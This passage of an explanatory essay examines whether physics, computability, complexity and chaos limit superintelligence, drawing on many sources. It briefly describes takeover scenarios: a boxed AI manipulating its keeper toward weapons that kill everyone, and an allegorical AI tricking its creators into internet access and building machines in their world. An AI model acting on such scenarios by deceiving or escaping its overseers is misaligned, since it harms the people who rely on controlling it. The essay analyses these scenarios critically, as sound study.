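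The figures for energy and speed make the first option implausible. Even if the brain were as efficient as physics allows, that would only limit what a machine could do with the brain's 20 watts. A data centre drawing 20 megawatts has a million times as much power. The brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on energy from food, but these are biological constraints rather than laws of physics, and they don't apply to computers.

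More computing may add little on some tasks, but the bounds in this section cannot settle this because they apply only to the number of operations and bits. Two computers that perform the same number of operations can achieve very different results if one has a better algorithm. So it would also be wrong to conclude from these bounds that a kilogram of matter computing at 10⁴⁰ operations a second would be 10²⁵ times as intelligent as a person.

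A few researchers have tried to connect intelligence to physical units more directly. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, treats learning as a search for a short program that explains the data. If the shortest suitable program is H bits long, a search with no prior knowledge takes work proportional to 2 to the power H, so each extra bit doubles the work. Özkural measures this work in energy, and also in the volume a computation occupies multiplied by the time it takes.

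Lloyd had earlier estimated that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Özkural calculates that even a search on this scale could be sure of finding only programs of up to about 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of plain text. On the same assumptions, in a year a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could search up to about 74 bits. Lloyd's one-kilogram machine, more than 10³⁵ times as fast, could reach about 192 bits, less than three times the length.

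This is a severe limit on blind search, but people routinely learn things that take far more than 400 bits to describe. They build on what they already know, which makes the next step short enough to find. Özkural also stresses the importance of learning in increments. A superintelligence could also learn this way, so the limit is no reason to expect it to stop near human ability.

Other measures rate efficiency. Özkural cites a proposal by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to rate a learning system in bits per second per joule. In 2025 Elija Perrier proposed "watts per intelligence", which compares the power a system uses with its performance and draws on Landauer's principle to set a minimum. These measures could help an engineer choose between designs, but they do not rank minds by ability. A data centre that used a thousand times as much energy as a person on every problem would score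 badly, even if it solved problems that no group of people could.

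## What cannot be computed, proved or solved quickly

More energy and hardware can push back most of the limits that physics sets on a computer, but there are some questions that no computer could answer even with unlimited energy, time and memory. There are others that a computer could certainly answer, but perhaps not before the Sun burns out. Mathematicians have proved that the unanswerable questions exist. For most of the slow ones, though, nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, and in October 2026 AI models disproved one of the best-known conjectures on the subject.

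### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually halt, and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine which will happen for every possible program and input.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, H. A programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers "halts", and stops if H answers "loops". Now suppose D is given its own text. If H answers "halts", D loops, and if H answers "loops", D halts. H is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

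This rules out a single method that is right about every program, but not a checker that is right about most of the programs people write and sometimes returns "don't know". The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with no outside input has a finite number of internal states, so somebody could in principle watch it until it halted or repeated a state, which would mean it was looping. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this could take a very long time.

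Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to almost anything a program might do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, such as sending out a user's password, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. For any program P, we can build a new one that runs P with its output switched off and then sends the password. The new program sends the password only if P halts, so a method that could always tell whether a program sends the password would also solve the halting problem.

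Because of Rice's theorem, even a superintelligence could not take arbitrary software and always tell whether it was safe. The same limit applies to human inspectors who follow a fixed method, because a program could carry out that method. A superintelligence therefore has no infallible way to check every possible design for its successor, nor do people have one for checking every possible superintelligence. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or stop an engineer from writing a program together with a proof that it behaves well. Superintelligences and people would both do better with systems designed to be easy to check.

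### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine could check every proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem, which states that if a formal system covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

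The halting problem shows why. Mathematicians can translate "program P halts" into a statement about whole numbers. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and could settle every such statement about halting. A computer could then find out whether any given program halts by listing all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached one that settled the question. Turing showed that no computer can determine this for every program, so any formal system that proves only true statements must leave some statements about halting unsettled.

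Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Together the results rule out a fixed set of axioms that settles all of arithmetic. Mathematicians can always add an axiom that settles a particular statement, so the results don't show that any question is beyond all proof. The enlarged system will still have gaps of its own. A superintelligence would also have gaps in what it could prove, though it could still prove far more than people can.

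The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that this limit does not apply to human minds. They began by supposing that a machine could prove everything a human mathematician can. The machine follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to a formal system, and Gödel's method produces a statement that amounts to "this machine cannot prove this statement". If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove the statement, which is therefore true. Lucas and Penrose argued that the mathematician can see that it is true and so can do something the machine can't. They concluded that no machine can match the human mind.

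The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that the statement is true *if the machine is consistent*, and the machine can prove this too. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that the machine is consistent, and there is little reason to think anybody could know this about a system complicated enough to reproduce all of human mathematics. Good logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a formal system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. People also have the same kind of limit as the machine. Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everybody else can see that it is true.

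Most logicians and philosophers reject the Lucas-Penrose argument. Even if it were sound, it would show only that humans have an advantage on some peculiar statements in logic. A machine could do worse than people on those and still outperform them at chemistry, persuasion or war.

### Problems that take too long

Many practical problems have an obvious method that takes far too long. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman wants the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns home. The obvious method is to check every tour. With n cities and a fixed starting point, there are n − 1 choices for the next city, then n − 2, and so on. Since each tour has the same length in both directions, this leaves (n − 1)!/2 tours to check.

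A cleverer method, known since the 1960s, builds long routes from the best short ones and takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. The table shows how long each method would take on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s.

| Cities | Possible tours | Time to check every tour | Time for the 2ⁿ method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.06 seconds | A trillionth of a second |
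| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 140,000 years | A billionth of a second |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁵⁴ years | 1 second |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹³⁰ years | 40,000 years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with exhaustive search. In a year, this computer could check every tour of 26 cities, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, more than 10³² times as fast, could check every tour of 47. The 2ⁿ method helps much more, but each extra city still doubles the work.

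Complexity theorists want to know whether a much better method exists. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n, the time grows no faster than nᵏ for some constant k. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a tour shorter than 10,000 kilometres may be hard, but anybody can check a proposed tour by adding up the distances.

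In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example, the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A fast method for this problem, the travelling salesman problem or any of tens of thousands of others would give a fast method for all of them. If such a method exists, P equals NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved this.

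### Which of these limits are proved

Researchers who could not prove that P and NP differ often assumed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which is like choosing guests from n people under rules with three parts, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carla". The task is to find out whether any of the 2ⁿ possible guest lists satisfies every rule. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest cases, for some constant c greater than zero. This means each extra person would multiply the work by at least some fixed factor.

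The hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model, with no human input, found an algorithm faster than the hypothesis allows on 16 October 2026. An OpenAI model independently found one too, and both companies published computer-checked proofs in the last week of October. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively.

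The discovery has almost no practical effect. The new algorithms take a number of steps that grows only slightly more slowly than an exponential, and the saving appears only on enormous inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the discovery doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem even in theory, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best known method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps.

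The episode still shows the risk of treating a conjecture as a law. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed several assumptions that researchers used to argue that problems were hard. He granted that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. One of them, a strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has since been disproved along with the ordinary version. An OpenAI model proved another, the Unique Games Conjecture, in October 2026. Turing's and Gödel's results, by contrast, are theorems, so no future discovery will overturn them.

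AI models have also added to the list of proved limits. In November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. VP and VNP are algebraic relatives of P and NP, and the proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, and a computer can calculate it quickly. Although the permanent only adds those same products, no method that uses only addition and multiplication can calculate it in a polynomial number of steps.

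The proofs establish a limit on how quickly the permanent can be computed, but the problem could be far harder than that limit implies. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's lower bound grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows. The bound amounts to n raised to a power that grows only as the cube root of the logarithm of n. Ignoring an unknown constant, that power is only about 2.4 for a table with a million rows.

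A day after these proofs, OpenAI established an exact limit on how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers must grow with their size. For two n-by-n tables, the method taught in school takes about n³ steps. In October an OpenAI model had found a method whose number of steps grows essentially as n to the power 9/4, and in November one proved that no method can have slower growth.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had expected a lower bound on matrix multiplication to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. His confidence that P ≠ NP is true has barely moved, falling from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and rising to 96% after the proofs about VP and VNP.

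Fortnow also believes that P and NP are different, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network, and he sees no good way to do that. He compares setting language models to work on the problem to getting cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the Moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. The reader added that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must also once have seemed to require checking every arrangement, which would be impossible.

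Fortnow's record gives some reason to doubt his forecast, since he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years. But nobody has shown that the methods behind the new proofs carry over to P versus NP. The two men disagree about when a proof will arrive, not about what computers can do. A proof that P and NP are different would not make any problem harder than it is today, and a proof that they are equal would change what a superintelligence could do only if it came with an algorithm fast enough to use.

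### Hard problems in practice

Some writers argue that complexity will prevent AI from ever becoming very powerful. Ramez Naam suggests that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows faster than the intelligence of the result. He calculates that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself.

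Gwern replies more broadly that the argument needs several premises, most of them doubtful. It assumes that the problems an AI has to solve are as hard as the worst cases that theorists study. But we can infer little about typical cases from worst-case bounds. The table above shows that 100 cities are too many for the 2ⁿ method, yet mathematicians have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities by using methods that rule out most tours without examining them. These methods work well on many real maps, though nobody can guarantee that they will on all maps. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) makes the similar point that people now rarely run into a problem too hard for their software unless they look for one. Cryptographers do look for such problems, because a good code has to be hard to break every time.

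The argument also assumes that only a perfect answer is useful. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from shortening such a route further.

Approximation also has limits. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that since 1976 researchers have had a fast method that always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city is never a short cut. In 2020 a team lowered that factor, but only by 1/10³⁶. For some other problems, the limit on fast approximation is now known exactly. Suppose an organiser wants to divide people into two teams to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible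 number. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many problems of this kind, guaranteeing even a slightly better approximation is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

This qualifies Gwern's reply only slightly, because these results are also about worst-case guarantees and limit speed only if P and NP are different. The method that guarantees a tour within 50% of the shortest differs from the methods that came within 0.05% on the world tour mainly in what anyone can prove about it.

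Another doubtful premise is that slightly better solutions bring only slightly better results. Gwern's counterexample is chess. Judging by their ratings, Komodo, a leading program in 2016, should score about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If it won 94% of games and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess is a very hard problem in the theorist's sense, and Komodo was nowhere near solving it, but it only had to make fewer mistakes than its opponent. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly says that robots wouldn't need to solve NP problems quickly to take over the world, only to have better rules of thumb than people do.

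Gwern shows that complexity theory cannot prove that AI will be weak, but this does not show that AI will be strong. A small advantage builds up when an agent can use it repeatedly against a rival, as in chess or investing, but it may matter very little in a task where both already perform close to the best possible level. Gwern accepts that establishing limits on an AI's abilities would require a much more detailed analysis of particular tasks and resources.

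### No free lunch

Another mathematical argument against superintelligence is that nothing can be good at everything. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

The same is true of a simple game in which a program is given the first nine digits of a ten-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the tenth. For every possible first nine digits, one string ends in 0 and another ends in 1, so any rule for guessing is right on exactly 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Guessing 1 after 010101010 does no better, averaged over all the strings, than guessing 0.

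The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses this idea against superintelligence in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. Such an organism would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says nobody could build this creature, even though it can be defined, because adapting an animal to one environment tends to make it less fit for others. He thinks intelligence involves the same trade-offs, and that specialists will always beat a generalist at their own tasks.

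Hoel concedes that the theorems treat all possible problems as equally likely, so he prefers to rely on a looser "No Free Lunch principle". This concession weakens the argument considerably, because the real world is not a uniform mixture of all possible problems. Almost all long strings of digits have no pattern, but the world has regularities, such as day following night and dropped objects falling, and a method that looks for them will beat one that ignores them. If the theorems did rule out general ability in the real world, they would also rule out human general ability, since people would do no better on average than random guessing. One of Hoel's readers pointed out that people outperform lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorems.

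The looser principle may well be partly true. Any system has finite resources, so at some point getting better at one thing must make it worse at another. But as the same reader said, nobody has shown that this point is anywhere near human ability. Evolution adapted human brains to problems such as throwing stones at mammoths, and a system without that ability could use the resources for something else. It could also use a specialist program for each task. Hoel's version of superintelligence would have to perform every function perfectly, which the usual definition does not require.

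Hoel first published the essay in 2017. In a later note he stood by his principle but accepted that single AI systems had since become good at many tasks. He also said he expected to see AI as general as a human in his lifetime.

### AIXI, the perfect agent

One answer to no free lunch is to count some problems more heavily than others. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 when they proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence, which scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments. An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. The score is

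Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and Σ adds up the results for all environments. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the score. In the guessing game, the string that keeps alternating has a shorter description than the one that breaks the pattern at the last digit, so an agent scores higher by guessing that the pattern will continue.

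AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent that gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. It then works out what each program predicts for every possible course of action and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent can beat its average score under these weights. An agent built for chess could still beat it at chess, at least until AIXI had learned the rules. The weights are also partly arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. For example, it may assign such a high probability to permanent punishment for any change in its behaviour that it never tries anything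 new.

The halting problem makes AIXI impossible to build. To find the programs that fit its observations, AIXI would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Hutter also described a version that a computer could run, which considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, as in Özkural's blind search. Trying every 1,000-bit program would mean running about 10³⁰¹ programs before each action, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe.

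AIXI is an unreachable ceiling on this measure of intelligence, and we can't infer from it how close a practical machine could come. But machines could overtake people without reaching it. For example, mathematicians have known for more than a century that a perfect way to play chess exists. Nobody has found it, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

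## What can be predicted and learned from observation

Unlike a chess program, which is given the rules and the position of every piece, an agent in the wider world has to learn the rules by observation and never sees the exact state of the world. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence without these limits. It knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all this information. Laplace wrote that for such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past.

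If Laplace was right about the world, a mind should keep getting better at forecasting as it comes closer to his ideal of complete knowledge. Heninger and Johnson wrote their post for AI Impacts partly to answer this idea. They leave open whether the laws of nature fix the future exactly. They object that every measurement has some error, and that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present allows approximate predictions only for a limited time.

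### The prediction horizon

That time is roughly

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here t is how long a forecast stays useful, δ is the error in measuring the starting state, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which small errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the error in the predicted position of a buoy drifting at sea doubles every day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day. An error of one metre then grows to a kilometre in about ten days. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because an error grows a millionfold in about 20 doublings. Another millionfold improvement would add another 20 days. A faster computer would help only if errors in the calculation were part of the problem.

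Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead one can predict the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks. The disks have a radius of two centimetres and are at least five centimetres apart. Two balls on slightly different paths hit the curved edge of a disk at different angles, so the gap between them is at least five times as wide by the next disk. An error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and by then nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

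Heninger claims that no intelligence could predict further than this, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle stops anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits how precisely anyone can fix position and momentum together, and for an 80-gram ball it allows a starting error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure even smaller movements of heavy mirrors. But the mistake makes little difference to the argument, since ten million times the precision would add only about ten more bounces to the prediction.

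### The limit on weather forecasts

The formula overestimates how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones because they begin in clouds, which change within hours, while large weather systems take days. Each further reduction in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, endless improvements would add only eight days in total. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* distinguishes this "real" butterfly effect from the simpler chaos in the three-equation model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963.

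In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig measured the effect in a physics-based forecasting model. They ran the model from slightly different starting states and reduced the differences in steps from today's typical measurement error to a thousandth of it. The logarithmic formula held until the differences were about a tenth of today's error. Below that, each reduction lengthened useful forecasts by less, and they levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

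That figure depends on how much error a user will accept. In a talk, Hakim (2025) cited an estimate of about 17 days, five more than current forecasts achieve, which forecasters might reach in 40 to 50 years if they keep improving at the recent rate. The traditional figure of two weeks dates from the 1960s. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes a scientist who saw no reason for a single number, since the limit should vary with region, altitude and type of weather.

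AI has already brought forecasts closer to this limit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI forecasts' errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to one extra day of warning.

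Another result suggests that the limit itself may be further away. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran Google DeepMind's AI weather model, GraphCast, for dates throughout 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86%. In the longest runs, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

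Nobody can forecast this way, because the method requires knowing the answer in advance. The adjustments reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in a second AI model, so some of them were evidently correcting GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in measuring the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim still think the real atmosphere must be predictable for about this long on large scales, because otherwise no starting state could have kept GraphCast close to it.

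Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question because none of the AI models they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors.

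*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how AI models can forecast weather so well without reproducing the butterfly effect. The weather records used in training leave out small, fast motions, so a model can learn how clouds usually affect large weather systems without learning how quickly those clouds spread errors. In a toy atmosphere, AI models trained on every detail showed butterfly-like error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the large scales. If this explanation is right, the absence of the butterfly effect in AI models is poor evidence that the atmosphere lacks one.

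The dispute is about whether the limit for daily forecasts is two weeks or about a month. Neither limit would allow a forecast for a particular afternoon next season. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the general rule that no model can usefully forecast day-to-day weather once the initial uncertainty has grown as large as the weather's normal variation.

### Chaos in the brain

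AI Impacts also investigated the human brain, though its evidence there is weaker. The table lists the pinball and weather results alongside the main figures from AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) and *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023).

| System | How fast errors grow | How firm the claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified pinball | At least fivefold per bounce | Proved from geometry |
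| Weather | Doubling in about a day, and faster for tiny errors | Strong evidence from simulations; the exact limit is in dispute |
| Connected neurons from a guinea pig | Doubling every 5 to 10 thousandths of a second | Measured in experiments |
| Human brain during an epileptic seizure | Doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | Estimated from electrical recordings |
| Human brain at other times | Unknown | Researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise |
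| Financial markets | Unknown | Plausible, but hard to tell from noise |
| The Earth's mantle | Probably no faster than over 100,000 years | Possible chaos, but too slow to matter to people |

Individual neurons can clearly behave chaotically. But this would make a person unpredictable in principle only if chaos amplified tiny disturbances at every scale, from atoms through proteins and cells to the whole brain. If one level in between removed the disturbances, as a computer chip does by forcing every signal to be a 0 or a 1, the levels above could still be predictable. AI Impacts thinks chaos probably does amplify disturbances at every scale in at least some part of the brain in some circumstances, but admits that this is hard to show.

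A chaotic system can also become orderly. The neurons that process smells in a rabbit normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise, they settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell.

*Chaos in Humans* states that nobody could ever completely predict or control the dynamics of a human brain, which is a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports. It may well be true of every detail of neural activity, but it implies less about behaviour, since a person's neurons could fire differently every morning and the person could still catch the same train. Heninger and Johnson are more careful in their own post, where they call such limits on predicting behaviour only "likely".

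Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make it far harder, perhaps impossible, to build an AI by copying a human brain in software. AI Impacts says that where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would diverge from the original in less than a second. But a copy doesn't have to think the same thoughts as the original to be equally intelligent. Chaos would be a real obstacle if the brain's abilities depended on it in a way that an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers could not imitate. AI Impacts considers this plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

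### Acting without a forecast

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* describes a kind of story people tell about superintelligence, in which an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories building weapons that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because the plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. This seems right, provided the AI cannot intervene again after its first remark. But few people's worries depend on that story, and an agent that can keep watching and correcting its plan needs much less foresight.

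*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out humans. The argument is that superintelligence is impossible because planning requires prediction and much of the world is chaotic. But humans face the same chaos and plan well enough to reach the Moon. To save the argument, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities that exist, and the post argues that there is no good reason to assume this. There is also no good estimate of how much remains to be found, though ECMWF's AI forecasts are a small piece of evidence. They beat physics-based forecasts that people had spent decades refining, so there were still patterns to find, but their errors were only 5 to 15% lower.

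An agent can also change a system that it cannot predict. A double pendulum, made of two rods hinged end to end, swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough holds it upright. Heninger observes that expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that brings it back, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that require genius.

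Chaos can even let us steer a system with less effort, because a small push in the right direction grows just as an error does. In the early 1980s, NASA used very little fuel to send an old satellite to a comet, by making small, well-timed changes to its path around the Earth and the Moon.

According to AI Impacts, controlling a system requires corrections of the same kind as the disturbances, applied before the disturbances grow too large. If atomic noise in the brain affects what someone thinks, complete control of their thoughts would require atom-sized corrections inside their head several times a second. Most kinds of power over people do not require this. A prison controls where its inmates sleep without controlling their neurons, and persuasion does not depend on a perfect forecast.

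A small advantage in prediction can also build up with repetition, as it does in chess. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 equal, independent, even-money bets has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. Repetition doesn't help with a gamble that an agent can take only once. It also works less well in markets, where other traders look for the same patterns and remove them by trading on them.

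The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, because long-term planning relies more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding the best rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would also explain the data. It accepts that each gain in intelligence brings less benefit in a chaotic setting, but doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence.

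### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Perfect forecasting would be impossible even in a world without chaos or quantum randomness. David Wolpert, who co-developed the no free lunch theorems, proved this in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). His results apply to any physical device that people can set up to answer a question about the world, whether by predicting, observing or remembering.

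Every such device has some question it cannot answer correctly. The simplest is "Will you answer no to this question?" If the device answers yes, it has not answered no, so yes is wrong. If it answers no, it has done what the question asked about, so no is also wrong.

Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot both be infallible about each other if people can choose the question for each independently. Suppose somebody asks the first device what the second will answer, and asks the second for the opposite of what the first will answer. The two answers match if the first device is right and differ if the second is right, so they cannot both be right. At most one superintelligence in the world could therefore infallibly predict all the others.

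These theorems rule out certainty, but a system that was right 99% of the time would not violate them. They also allow prediction in one direction, so a superintelligence could in principle predict people who could not predict it. A person who hears a forecast that they will order tea can always order coffee, but the forecaster can keep the forecast secret. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that even a public forecast that people react to can be accurate, provided their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. If a warning of heavy traffic would persuade some drivers to stay at home, the forecaster can look for a traffic figure that will still be correct after they do.

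A superintelligence would also have trouble simulating itself. A complete simulation of its own future would have to include the simulation it was running, which would have to include another, and so on without end. The superintelligence would have to rely on a simplified picture of itself, which is good enough for many purposes. People use one when they predict that they will be asleep at three in the morning.

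### How much a few observations can teach

To make forecasts, an agent has to learn from data how the world works. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a story, "That Alien Message", about how little data might be enough. In the story, a humanity with an average IQ of 140 sees stars change brightness, one every second, in a pattern that turns out to be a picture from another universe. The picture contains about four million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later.

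The scientists work out much of the other universe's physics from a handful of such pictures. They eventually learn that the senders are slow and not very bright, trick them into providing internet access, and build molecular machines in the senders' world. The humans represent an AI, and the senders represent the people who built it.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data limits what anyone can learn, since each bit can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But at that maximum rate, 20 bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and one uncompressed frame from a modest webcam contains more than seven million bits. By this measure, human scientists use very little of the information they receive.

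The computational physicist who posts as titotal replied that no superintelligence could deduce Newton's theory of gravity, let alone Einstein's, from three webcam frames. Three frames give only three heights for the apple. A path with constant acceleration can fit any three heights exactly, so three frames are not enough to test whether the acceleration is constant. Under Newton's law, gravity gets stronger closer to the Earth, but over a one-metre fall it changes by about three parts in ten million, which is far too little to see in a picture a thousand pixels high. Einstein's corrections to Newton near the Earth's surface are smaller still, at less than one part in a billion.

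Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they appear to. Yudkowsky claims that the AI would have general relativity among its hypotheses, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. Titotal denies that the AI could tell from the frames that general relativity was true. An AI could think of the theory without being able to tell that it was true, because thinking of a theory needs little or no data. Bernhard Riemann, for example, had no evidence that space was curved when he worked out the geometry that Einstein later used.

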